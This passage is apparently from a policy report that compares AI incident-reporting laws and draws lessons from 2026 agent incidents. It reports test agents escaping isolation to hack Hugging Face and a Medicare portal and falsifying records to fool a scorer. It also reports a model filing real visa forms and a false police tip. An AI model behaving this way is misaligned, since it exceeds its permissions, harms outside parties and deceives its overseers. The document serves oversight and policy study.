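The guidance on Article 73 also appears to be unfinished. The Act required the Commission to issue it by August 2, 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September and took comments until November. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the main aim of reporting as an "early warning system" that lets authorities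 identify harmful patterns.

### The most capable general-purpose models

The EU's other main duty, in Article 55, has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this status for any model that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Companies must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

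"Without undue delay" does not specify a number of days, and it is also unclear which events companies must report. If an agent breaks into another company's server but injures nobody and destroys nothing, the event may not match any of the four results in the definition. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, consider it arguable that the definition excludes such a break-in. They note that the Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches but are not binding. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the best-known case of 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Developers trying to comply and officials deciding whether to penalise them therefore have to guess which incidents the law covers.

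The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission, provides much of the missing detail. Developers can choose whether to sign it. Those that do can use it to show how they comply with Article 55, while those that don't must find another way to show it. The Code sets these deadlines for a first report, counting from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

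- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out of the company
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The five-day category matters most for AI agents because it lists a kind of event that the Act's definition does not. For example, if a signatory learns on March 1 that an attacker used its model to steal a hospital's records, it should send a first report by March 6. It should then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

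The Code also specifies what the reports should contain. The developer gives the dates, the harm, the people affected, the model involved and the chain of events. It describes its response and recommends what the authorities should do. It also analyses the root cause, including the prompts and outputs that led to the harm and any safeguard that failed, and reports any related patterns from its monitoring, which can include data on near misses. An official could learn much more from this than from a press report, and might be able to warn other developers about the same weakness.

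Companies may fear that such a detailed account will incriminate them. The Commission's reporting template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal points out. This protects companies much less than a safe harbour would, because the Commission does not promise to ignore what it reads. It can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

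Signatories also commit to monitoring their models after release. The Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, opening anonymous reporting channels, searching public forums and malware for signs of misuse, and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. Signatories should also give suitable independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, so that outsiders can look for risks the company has missed. But most of the information from this monitoring goes into the company's own risk assessments, and the AI Office sees conclusions and examples rather than regular figures on how people use the model.

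A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers the security of software and other digital products. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since September 11, 2026. They must send an early warning within 24 hours. They must report an exploited vulnerability even if they know of no victim who has suffered serious harm. The law is not specific to AI, and it would not cover an AI product that gave dangerous medical advice while its security remained intact.

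### California, New York and Illinois

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that an agent has escaped from its control, according to Fischer and Presta. Most binding reporting duties come from state law.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident". Only the law's other main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, depend on annual revenue above $500 million. The statute counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

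- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

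California defines a catastrophic risk much as Illinois does, by mass casualties or very costly damage. These definitions exclude much that a government might want to know. Companies would not have to report the theft of a leading model's weights if the thieves had not yet hurt anyone with them. They would also not have to report a death after a chatbot encouraged someone's suicidal thoughts, unless it fitted one of the four categories. Under the EU's definition, a single death can be enough. A biased screening tool is far outside the law's scope.

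Deception is the only reporting trigger that does not require anyone to suffer harm, so it covers one kind of near miss. This kind is important because a model that can deceive its developer may also be able to hide other failures. However, developers can report only the deception they discover.

A Californian developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. This is much less than the EU's Code requires and doesn't include an analysis of the cause.

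The public does not see these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that combines and anonymises them. With so few developers and such a high threshold, the first summary could easily be empty.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for the developers the act covers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Fischer and Presta write that New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident as California.

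New York had considered a much broader reporting duty. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have counted a model's autonomous behaviour without a user's request, or the theft or escape of model weights, as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's. The amendments gave companies one standard instead of two, but removed a duty that might have applied to the agent escapes of 2026.

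Illinois's SB 315 also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the attorney general. The agency must also set up a way for the public to report incidents, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes. California has a similar channel. These channels could help where a developer has no logs, though people would find it hard to judge whether an event met the legal definition of an incident.

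Lawyers and analysts give different starting dates for the Illinois Act. Fischer and Presta write that it takes effect at the start of 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives January 1, 2028, as the start date for the main duties, including incident reports. The later date fits better with the state's first annual report on incidents, which the software distributor Carahsoft lists as due on January 1, 2029. Both dates may be right if the Act takes effect a year before its main duties do.

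### Regular reports on internal use

California also requires large developers to report regularly, even when no incident has occurred. Developers often use a new model internally for months before they sell it, for example to write code or do research. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. They must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and explain to the office in writing.

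Illinois imposes a similar duty, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). These summaries reach the authorities even when nothing has gone wrong, so an official could notice that a company had started letting agents run its experiments with less supervision. An audit shortly before the model went on sale would come too late to reveal this.

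The company assesses the risk itself, decides what to include in the summaries, and sends its conclusions without the underlying data. If a developer reported low risk every quarter, the state could not tell from them whether the developer's AI agents had attempted anything forbidden, or how much work they had done. The summaries cover only catastrophic risks inside the company, not the everyday use of its products.

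### China and other countries

China requires faster reports, mostly about network security. Under the national measures on cybersecurity incident reporting, which took effect in November 2025, most network operators must report incidents above a set severity within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure must do so within one hour. A leak of more than a million people's personal data or a direct loss of 5 million yuan (about $700,000) meets the threshold. An AI company would have to report a breach this large, but the measures do not cover a model that gives bad advice without visibly malfunctioning.

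China's 2023 rules on generative AI come closer to monitoring how people use a product. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities. No American state law on frontier models has an equivalent. Illegal content in China includes some political speech, so these reports can also help the government suppress dissent. Stein and Dunlop had this danger in mind when they warned about governments scanning conversations.

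Australia's critical infrastructure law gives operators 12 hours to report a cyber incident with a significant impact on a critical asset, so the duty falls on the victim. If an AI agent disrupted a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to report the attack, perhaps without knowing that an agent was responsible. The agent's developer might be able to tell from its logs, but would have no duty to report under that law. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, takes a similar approach to essential services and data centres.

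Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have created a reporting duty specific to AI. Those responsible for high-impact systems would have had to notify a minister if use of a system resulted in material harm or was likely to. Because the duty included likely harm, it would have covered some near misses. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended.

### The OECD's common form

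These countries could learn from each other's incidents more easily if they recorded them in the same way. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework for AI incidents. Its 29 items, seven of them mandatory, cover matters such as the harm, the people affected, the economic sector and the AI system involved. If France and Japan both used the framework, and a hospital in each country reported the same fault in a diagnostic tool, a search by sector and type of harm might find both reports even if the hospitals had described the fault differently.

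The framework is broader than most of the laws because it can record both incidents and what the OECD calls "AI hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident. But it is only a form, so it does not oblige any company to report, and governments can change the items or ignore them. When the European Commission announced its draft guidance on the *AI Act*, it said that it seeks alignment with the framework.

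### What the duties leave out

| Law | Who reports | Main trigger | First report due | Recipient | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (little practical effect before December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authority or AI Office | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident; the Code adds cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | Under the Code, only patterns related to a serious incident |
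| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | Exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | 24 hours | National cyber response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Some exploited vulnerabilities |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | Only some deception by models |
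| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Essentially as in California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | As in California |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027 or 2028) | Frontier developers | Essentially as in California | 72 hours; 24 for imminent danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general | As in California |
| China's cybersecurity measures | Network operators | Cyber incident above a set severity | 1 to 4 hours | Cyberspace regulator, or sector regulator and police | No |

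Under most of these laws, governments receive a small number of reports about severe events. These reports are useful in an emergency, and a short list of deaths may be enough to justify withdrawing a product. But severe events are rare, so a regulator that relies only on reports of them will learn slowly.

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by Zaheed Kara, recommends that the American states and the EU extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also proposes rules on which data developers must preserve, and independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, which the EU does not currently require. These changes would produce many more reports and would probably make a safe harbour more important.

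None of the incident duties in the table requires companies to report regularly how much people use their systems. Without that information, a state that received more reports than the year before could not tell whether agents had become more dangerous or customers had used them more, even if it had a complete record of near misses.

EU law treats the size of a product's audience as a sign of risk. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU every six months. Under the AI Act, the Commission can consider how many business customers and registered users a model has when it decides whether the model poses a systemic risk. But the number of users is a crude measure of exposure, because one person may ask a chatbot for a recipe once a month while another leaves an agent running all day.

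The AI Office could obtain more by asking companies for it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further information, including how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office stronger powers over products that a developer builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. The office can demand information, inspect premises and order a company to keep data that it would otherwise delete. Such an order could preserve the logs that an investigator needs, but only if the office learns of the problem before the company deletes them.

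The same article allows the AI Office to use the information it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the AI Act. The Office could examine ChatGPT's logs to check whether OpenAI was complying with the Act. But it probably could not give them to a statistics agency that wanted to compare AI use with employment in each region, which is the kind of link Stein and colleagues proposed.

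## How reporting worked in the AI agent incidents of 2026

The AI Office can order a company to keep its logs only after the Office learns that something has gone wrong. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acted without permission on the systems of companies and public bodies, and some of those organisations learned about it months later. These cases are probably the best test so far of whether reporting brings governments timely and useful information, but the test is biased because it can include only incidents that somebody noticed and made public.

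### Who found out when

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation reached the internet. Between July 10 and 13, they broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and announced it on July 16, apparently without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the company's own first alert to July 19. OpenAI connected the alert to the intrusion the next day, notified Hugging Face, and publicly admitted its models' involvement on July 21.

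Some OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. On July 5, after the agents' activity caused an outage, the security team opened an incident and later rebuilt the affected system. The managers who handled the outage did not know how significant the messages were, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. Nobody outside OpenAI knew about them, so no government could have acted on them either.

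The Australian case began three weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and texts tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by August 12, during a review of billions of old training and evaluation runs. On September 10, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information, and offered to brief the agency.

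Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on September 15, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), relaying the Guardian's reporting, adds that Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). His complaint was fair, but his government then took 12 days to ask the company for details.

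Published accounts date the break-in to either June 18 or June 19. Both are right, because it happened on June 19 in Australia, when it was still June 18 in the United States. OpenAI's email came 83 days later on either country's calendar. Published accounts give 84 days because they count from the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email.

In one of Anthropic's cases, none of which involved hacking, a model being tested was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department had not processed any of them when they were discovered. If Anthropic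 had caught the first application in May, it could have corrected the test before the model filed the other 19.

In another test, an Anthropic model was visiting randomly selected websites when it reached a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders. It wrote on the tip form, "I may have information regarding this case" (ABC News, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, 2026), though it had none. The police made the episode public on October 9 and criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). The tip may have been sent on July 18, a date that *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) attributes to a local television station. If that date is right, Anthropic took at least 75 days to report the tip, longer than the two months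 the police cited.

The timeline is least clear in Google's case. Its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google told the public almost two months later, and only because *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment.

In the table, the figures in brackets are days since the event began.

| Case | Event | Developer noticed | Told those affected | Told a government | Became public |
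|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 10–13 | July 19 (9) | July 20 or 21 (10–11) | EU AI Office; date unclear | July 16, by Hugging Face (6); July 21, by OpenAI (11) |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 (54) | September 10 (83) | Same notice | By September 24 (97) |
| Anthropic and the visa forms | One in May, 19 in August | Unclear | State Department; date unclear | Same notice | October (four to five months) |
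| Anthropic and the police tip | July 18 | Late September (about 65–74) | Early October (at least 75) | Same notice | October 9 (83) |
| Google and three companies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | After nearly two months |

Where the dates are known, most of the delay came before the developer noticed anything. Legal deadlines for reporting generally start when a company learns of an incident, so even a 24-hour deadline would have left the Philadelphia police uninformed for about nine weeks. Faster reporting would have helped more in Australia, where OpenAI knew about the break-in for at least 29 days before it sent the email. With a 72-hour deadline, the notice would have come almost four weeks earlier.

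OpenAI later apologised to Australia and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, rather than waiting to finish its investigation and send a detailed account. It had moved faster after the Hugging Face break-in, publishing preliminary findings a day after making the connection. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion by then, so OpenAI had less to gain from waiting.

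Early notices do contain mistakes. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the main model involved as "pre-release", and a week later it explained that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. But OpenAI could correct the mistake with a short update. Services Australia would have been better off with an incomplete email in August than a fuller one in September, because it needed only the name of the affected page to start looking for the weakness.

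### Which laws applied

According to GovAI, California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. This is unsurprising, because most of SB 53's reporting triggers require someone to suffer harm. The agents stole data and credentials, but nobody is known to have been hurt.

The law's deception trigger, which requires no injury, comes closest to covering these incidents. Some of the agents did tamper with records of their own work. But the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and outside investigators found that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, and only rarely people. A stricter official might still have argued that the trigger applied. Fischer and Presta conclude that no agent breakout so far has clearly met California's reporting threshold, or the very similar ones in New York and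 Illinois.

In the EU, lawyers disagree about whether a break-in that injured nobody counts as a "serious incident" and whether the AI Act covers such events at all. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have argued the Act's research exemption covers testing. OpenAI never intended to release the main model, which supports that argument. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did not describe as pre-release, was also involved, so the exemption is harder to claim for the whole incident.

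OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident anyway, as Herbosch notes. A less cooperative company could use either argument to justify saying nothing, and the Office might then learn of a break-in only from the victim or the press.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on August 2. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers. Mätzler writes that the document, titled "Simple request for information", was not so simple. Companies whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

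Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said on October 9 that the Commission had sent its first requests to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, as well as external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The question about test environments suggests that the Commission considers internal testing within its remit, regardless of how lawyers interpret the exemption. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic received a further request about the incidents themselves.

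Sources differ on whether this is an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI over Hugging Face and Anthropic over a separate case, in which one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had reportedly decided that the documents both companies volunteered were insufficient. Fischer and Presta also write of an investigation, but they rely on the Euronews report, which Constantin notes The Next Web had not verified. Virkkunen spoke only of requests for information and did not name the companies in her Dublin speech announcing that enforcement had begun. An authority can send such requests without accusing anyone of a breach, so "inquiry" is the safer word for now.

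### What METR's investigation established

In its first statement, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face and said they had wanted the solutions to the test. Most other information about the agents' behaviour comes from two reports published on August 26, one by OpenAI and one by outside investigators. The outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Two of the investigators work for METR, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

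About 1,200 agents had used the message board and some 700 had joined the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents. The investigators also revised their explanation of the motive. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, writes that the agents had found a way to cheat on any of the exercises within about four hours, but wrongly believed that the scorer would detect it. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

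The detail in an incident report affects which preventive measures officials can recommend. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and that 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198. An official who knew only that a cyber incident had occurred would probably have recommended stronger barriers around the tests. An official who knew about these exercises could also have told developers to remove them, or to give agents an acceptable way to give up.

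The investigation left large gaps. Under the agreement with OpenAI, the researchers did not assess how well the company's safeguards had worked, how much the agents had damaged its security, or how good its own investigation and repairs were. Almost all their data came from July 7 to 13, dates OpenAI had chosen. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and on July 19 they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes that nobody outside the company has independently investigated the events of that day.

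The evidence also had problems. Some messages were missing from the data. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, though Greenblatt describes the examples as easy to notice. There was too much text for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

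OpenAI also had the right to redact confidential information. The investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, and they took no payment for the work. Because OpenAI, the company under scrutiny, set the questions and the dates, this was not an accident investigation of the kind that follows a plane crash. It still produced a much fuller account of the cause than the American state laws would have required.

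### Incidents that happened before release

None of the agents in these five cases was working for a customer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and the one that broke into the Medicare portal was also internal. Anthropic's models filed the visa applications and the police tip during tests. An outside tester was using Gemini. The agents in Anthropic's three other break-ins and in the UK AI Security Institute's own testing accident weren't working for customers either.

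These incidents complicate the case for monitoring after release. A reporting duty limited to products on the market would have missed all of them, except possibly GPT-5.6 Sol's small part in the Hugging Face attack, and even that model was running in a test with reduced safeguards. Data on how many hospitals use a model, or what customers ask it to do, would not have revealed them either. Of the nine data points that Stein and colleagues suggest governments request, only incident reports could have covered these cases, and only if incidents during testing counted.

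The trouble started during testing, so an audit of only the finished model would have come too late. An audit of the company's internal controls, which *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends, might have found that the test environments leaked.

A better rule would trigger a report whenever an agent acts on somebody else's system without permission. It made no difference to the Philadelphia police whether the model that sent the tip was on sale. This rule would cover both laboratories and customers, and officials would not have to argue about exactly when a model was released.

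Released agents do not necessarily behave better than those in laboratories. Developers keep records of their own runs, which is how OpenAI found the Medicare break-in two months later. When a customer runs an agent through a cloud service that stores no requests or responses, nobody may be able to search for incidents in this way. Companies also often switch off safeguards for internal tests, which probably makes incidents more common there. The published cases do not show whether incidents are less common after release or only harder to find.

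### GovAI's proposals and the objections

Zaheed Kara's brief for GovAI appeared on September 18, after the Hugging Face reports and a few days before the Medicare case became public. It makes seven recommendations, most of which would have changed something in at least one of these cases:

1. Companies should have to report near misses. What OpenAI's staff saw in late May might have qualified.
2. The duty should cover training, evaluation and internal use, where all five cases occurred.
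3. Independent investigators should examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. With a legal mandate, they might have been able to look at July 19 as well.
4. It should be easier to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face would not have had to wait for OpenAI to come forward.
5. The rules should specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Governments should try out safe harbours, to encourage candid and early reports.
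7. Developers should have to plan how they will fix a failure. Someone should check that they have done it, and the rest of the industry should hear the lessons.

The last recommendation addresses a gap in voluntary reports, which often don't make clear what a developer changed after an incident or whether anyone checked the change. Anthropic has revised its evaluation process since the visa applications and the police tip, and OpenAI has promised stricter isolation for its tests. These changes are sensible, but other developers can copy them only if they learn what they are, and officials learn little from a promise until somebody checks that it was kept.

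Broader reporting could overwhelm the people who read the reports. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more cases of agents acting against their developers' intentions, across all the major AI companies. There could be far more near misses. If one run in a million contained a reportable near miss, a billion runs would produce a thousand reports. Most would be trivial, because the typical misbehaving agent takes a simple shortcut, such as finding an answer on a public website. Services Australia took five days to confirm one accurate warning, so an agency that received a thousand vague ones could easily overlook a serious one.

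Cost is a more manageable objection. A developer has to pay for the computing power and staff to search its logs, but the largest companies need to do this anyway to protect themselves, and OpenAI says it is already spending significantly more on monitoring its agents' reasoning. Independent investigations are harder to expand because few people have the skills. Even with AI assistance, three specialists could answer only some of the questions about one week at one company. GovAI would reserve investigations for sufficiently serious events, so the cost of its plan depends heavily on how serious a government decides an event must be.

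Safe harbours could ease the legal fears that Hoefer describes, but they would not make a company look for incidents. OpenAI had an incident to report to Australia only because it had reviewed its old runs. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report and would have missed no deadline. Governments would therefore have to require developers to search their preserved logs for incidents as well as report the ones they find.

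Treating events differently according to whom they affect could keep the number of reports manageable. A developer could send a short notice within days whenever its agent acted on an outsider's system without permission, which would have covered all five cases. For near misses that stayed inside the company, it could send totals every few months, with details of the most serious. It would also need to report the number of agent runs so that officials could calculate rates.

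## Whether linked data can show that an AI system causes harm

If developers reported the number of agent runs as well as the incidents, officials could calculate how often agents go wrong. Stein and colleagues expect linked data to reveal causes as well as rates. Drug regulators have tried to find causes this way for decades, and they still sometimes get contradictory answers, even though their records are much better than any that exist for AI.

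### Comparing incident rates

Suppose a regulator receives 40 reports of harm about one hypothetical chatbot, model A, and 30 about another, model B. The companies that host the models then disclose that people used A 80 million times and B 20 million times. Although A has more reports, B's rate is three times as high, at 1.5 reports per million uses compared with 0.5 for A. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because with this many reports the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.9 to 4.8.

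Linking the reports to usage reversed the ranking, but the regulator has still counted reports rather than harms. The expected number of reports is the number of uses, times the rate of harm per use, times the share of harms that people report. The regulator knows the number of reports and uses, but can't separate the rate of harm from the share reported. For example, model B might have a button for reporting harm under every answer, while A's users have to find a form on a website. The table shows the result if B's users are three times as likely to report a harm.

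| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 30 |
| Uses | 80 million | 20 million |
| Reports per million uses | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Share of harms that users report (assumed) | 1 in 30 | 1 in 10 |
| Harms | 1,200 | 300 |
| Harms per million uses | 15 | 15 |

Under these assumptions, the two models are equally harmful. If B's users were six times as likely to report, A would be more harmful.

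To estimate how many harms go unreported, someone has to look for them without relying on incident reports. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) describes a study of an English hospital in which researchers read patients' medical records. They found unplanned transfers to intensive care and unplanned returns to the operating theatre, none of which were in the hospital's incident reporting system. An application provider could similarly check a random sample of conversations for harmful answers, though this would miss whatever happened after the conversation.

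People may also use the two models for different things. Suppose both groups of users report harms equally readily, and every report concerns a conversation about a personal problem. If such conversations make up 16 million of A's uses and 12 million of B's, each model has 2.5 reports per million of them, and B looked worse only because they are a larger share of its uses. The regulator could discover this by also linking data on what people use each application for, which Stein and colleagues want governments to request.

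### The proportional reporting ratio

Regulators often have no figures on use. In that case, drug safety analysts calculate the proportional reporting ratio, which is the share of a product's reports that concern one kind of harm, divided by the same share for other products.

For example, a regulator might have 100 reports about one AI model, of which 20 concern self-harm. That is 20%. If 50 of its 1,000 reports about other models concern self-harm, the share for those models is 5%, and the ratio is 20% ÷ 5% = 4. In general, the ratio is

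[a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

where a is the number of the model's reports that concern the harm, b is the number of its other reports, and c and d are the same figures for the other models. By a common convention, a ratio of at least 2, based on at least three reports, is worth looking into if chance probably doesn't explain it.

If 20 of 100 complaints about one model concern self-harm, compared with 50 of 1,000 about other models, the ratio of the two shares is 4, but this does not mean that the model is four times as dangerous. If the developer fixed a billing fault that had caused 50 of the 100 complaints, 20 of the remaining 50 would concern self-harm, and the ratio would double to 8 even though no more people had been harmed. The ratio can also hide a danger. A newspaper story about a rival chatbot might prompt 150 more reports of self-harm involving the rival. The share for other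 models would then rise to 200 of 1,150, or about 17%, and the first model's ratio would fall from 4 to just over 1.

The reports also depend on who uses the model. If it runs a mental health app, many users were in distress before they opened it, so self-harm could account for a large share of the reports even if the app helps most people.

Drug regulators call an unusual pattern of this kind a signal, meaning a reason to investigate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must by law screen its adverse event reports every two weeks and publish potential signals every quarter, according to its *New safety information or potential signals of serious risks identified*. Other weaknesses of the reports are that some describe the same event twice and many lack detail, according to *Navigating through toxicological data*.

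### From a signal to a cause

In October 2010 the FDA approved dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots, to reduce strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. A large trial had found no significant difference in bleeding between dabigatran and warfarin, the older drug. The FDA then received an unexpected number of reports of bleeding, and the news media asked whether dabigatran was less safe than the trials had suggested. In December 2011 the agency warned of the risk.

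FDA investigators turned to insurance claims, which record both the drugs people receive and their later hospital stays. They found 1.6 gastrointestinal bleeds per 100,000 days of treatment with dabigatran, a lower rate than with warfarin, according to NEJM Clinician. Mary Ross Southworth and two FDA colleagues said "stimulated reporting" had given "a distorted estimate of the comparative bleeding rates", according to the blog of the medical journal NEJM. Doctors were probably quicker to report a bleed on a new drug that was in the news than one on warfarin, whose dangers they had known about for decades. A widely publicised death could increase reports about a chatbot in the same way.

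A later study, which compared 1,302 patients on dabigatran with 8,102 on warfarin, reached a different result from the claims data. Major bleeding affected 9.0% of the dabigatran patients and 5.9% of the warfarin patients, according to MDedge's *Dabigatran raises major bleeding risk*. After adjustment for many differences in the patients' health and backgrounds, the rate of major bleeding was 1.58 times as high with dabigatran, although bleeding inside the skull was slightly less common. Someone who had seen only one of these linked datasets could have been confident of the wrong answer. The results may differ because the studies used different adjustments, patients or definitions of bleeding.

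The FDA reached a firmer conclusion about GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes the weight-loss medicine Wegovy. It began an investigation in July 2023, after reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people taking them. It first pooled 91 trials, with 107,910 patients in total, that compared a GLP-1 drug with a placebo. The trials showed no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

The agency also examined insurance claims from 2.24 million people with type 2 diabetes. About half had started a GLP-1 drug, and the rest another kind of diabetes drug. This was a better comparison than one with the general population, because people with diabetes differ from other people in ways that could affect their risk of self-harm. After adjusting for the remaining differences it could measure, the FDA found no increase in intentional self-harm. In January 2026, after an investigation of two and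 a half years, it asked the manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal behaviour from the labels of three drugs. FDA (2026) describes both analyses.

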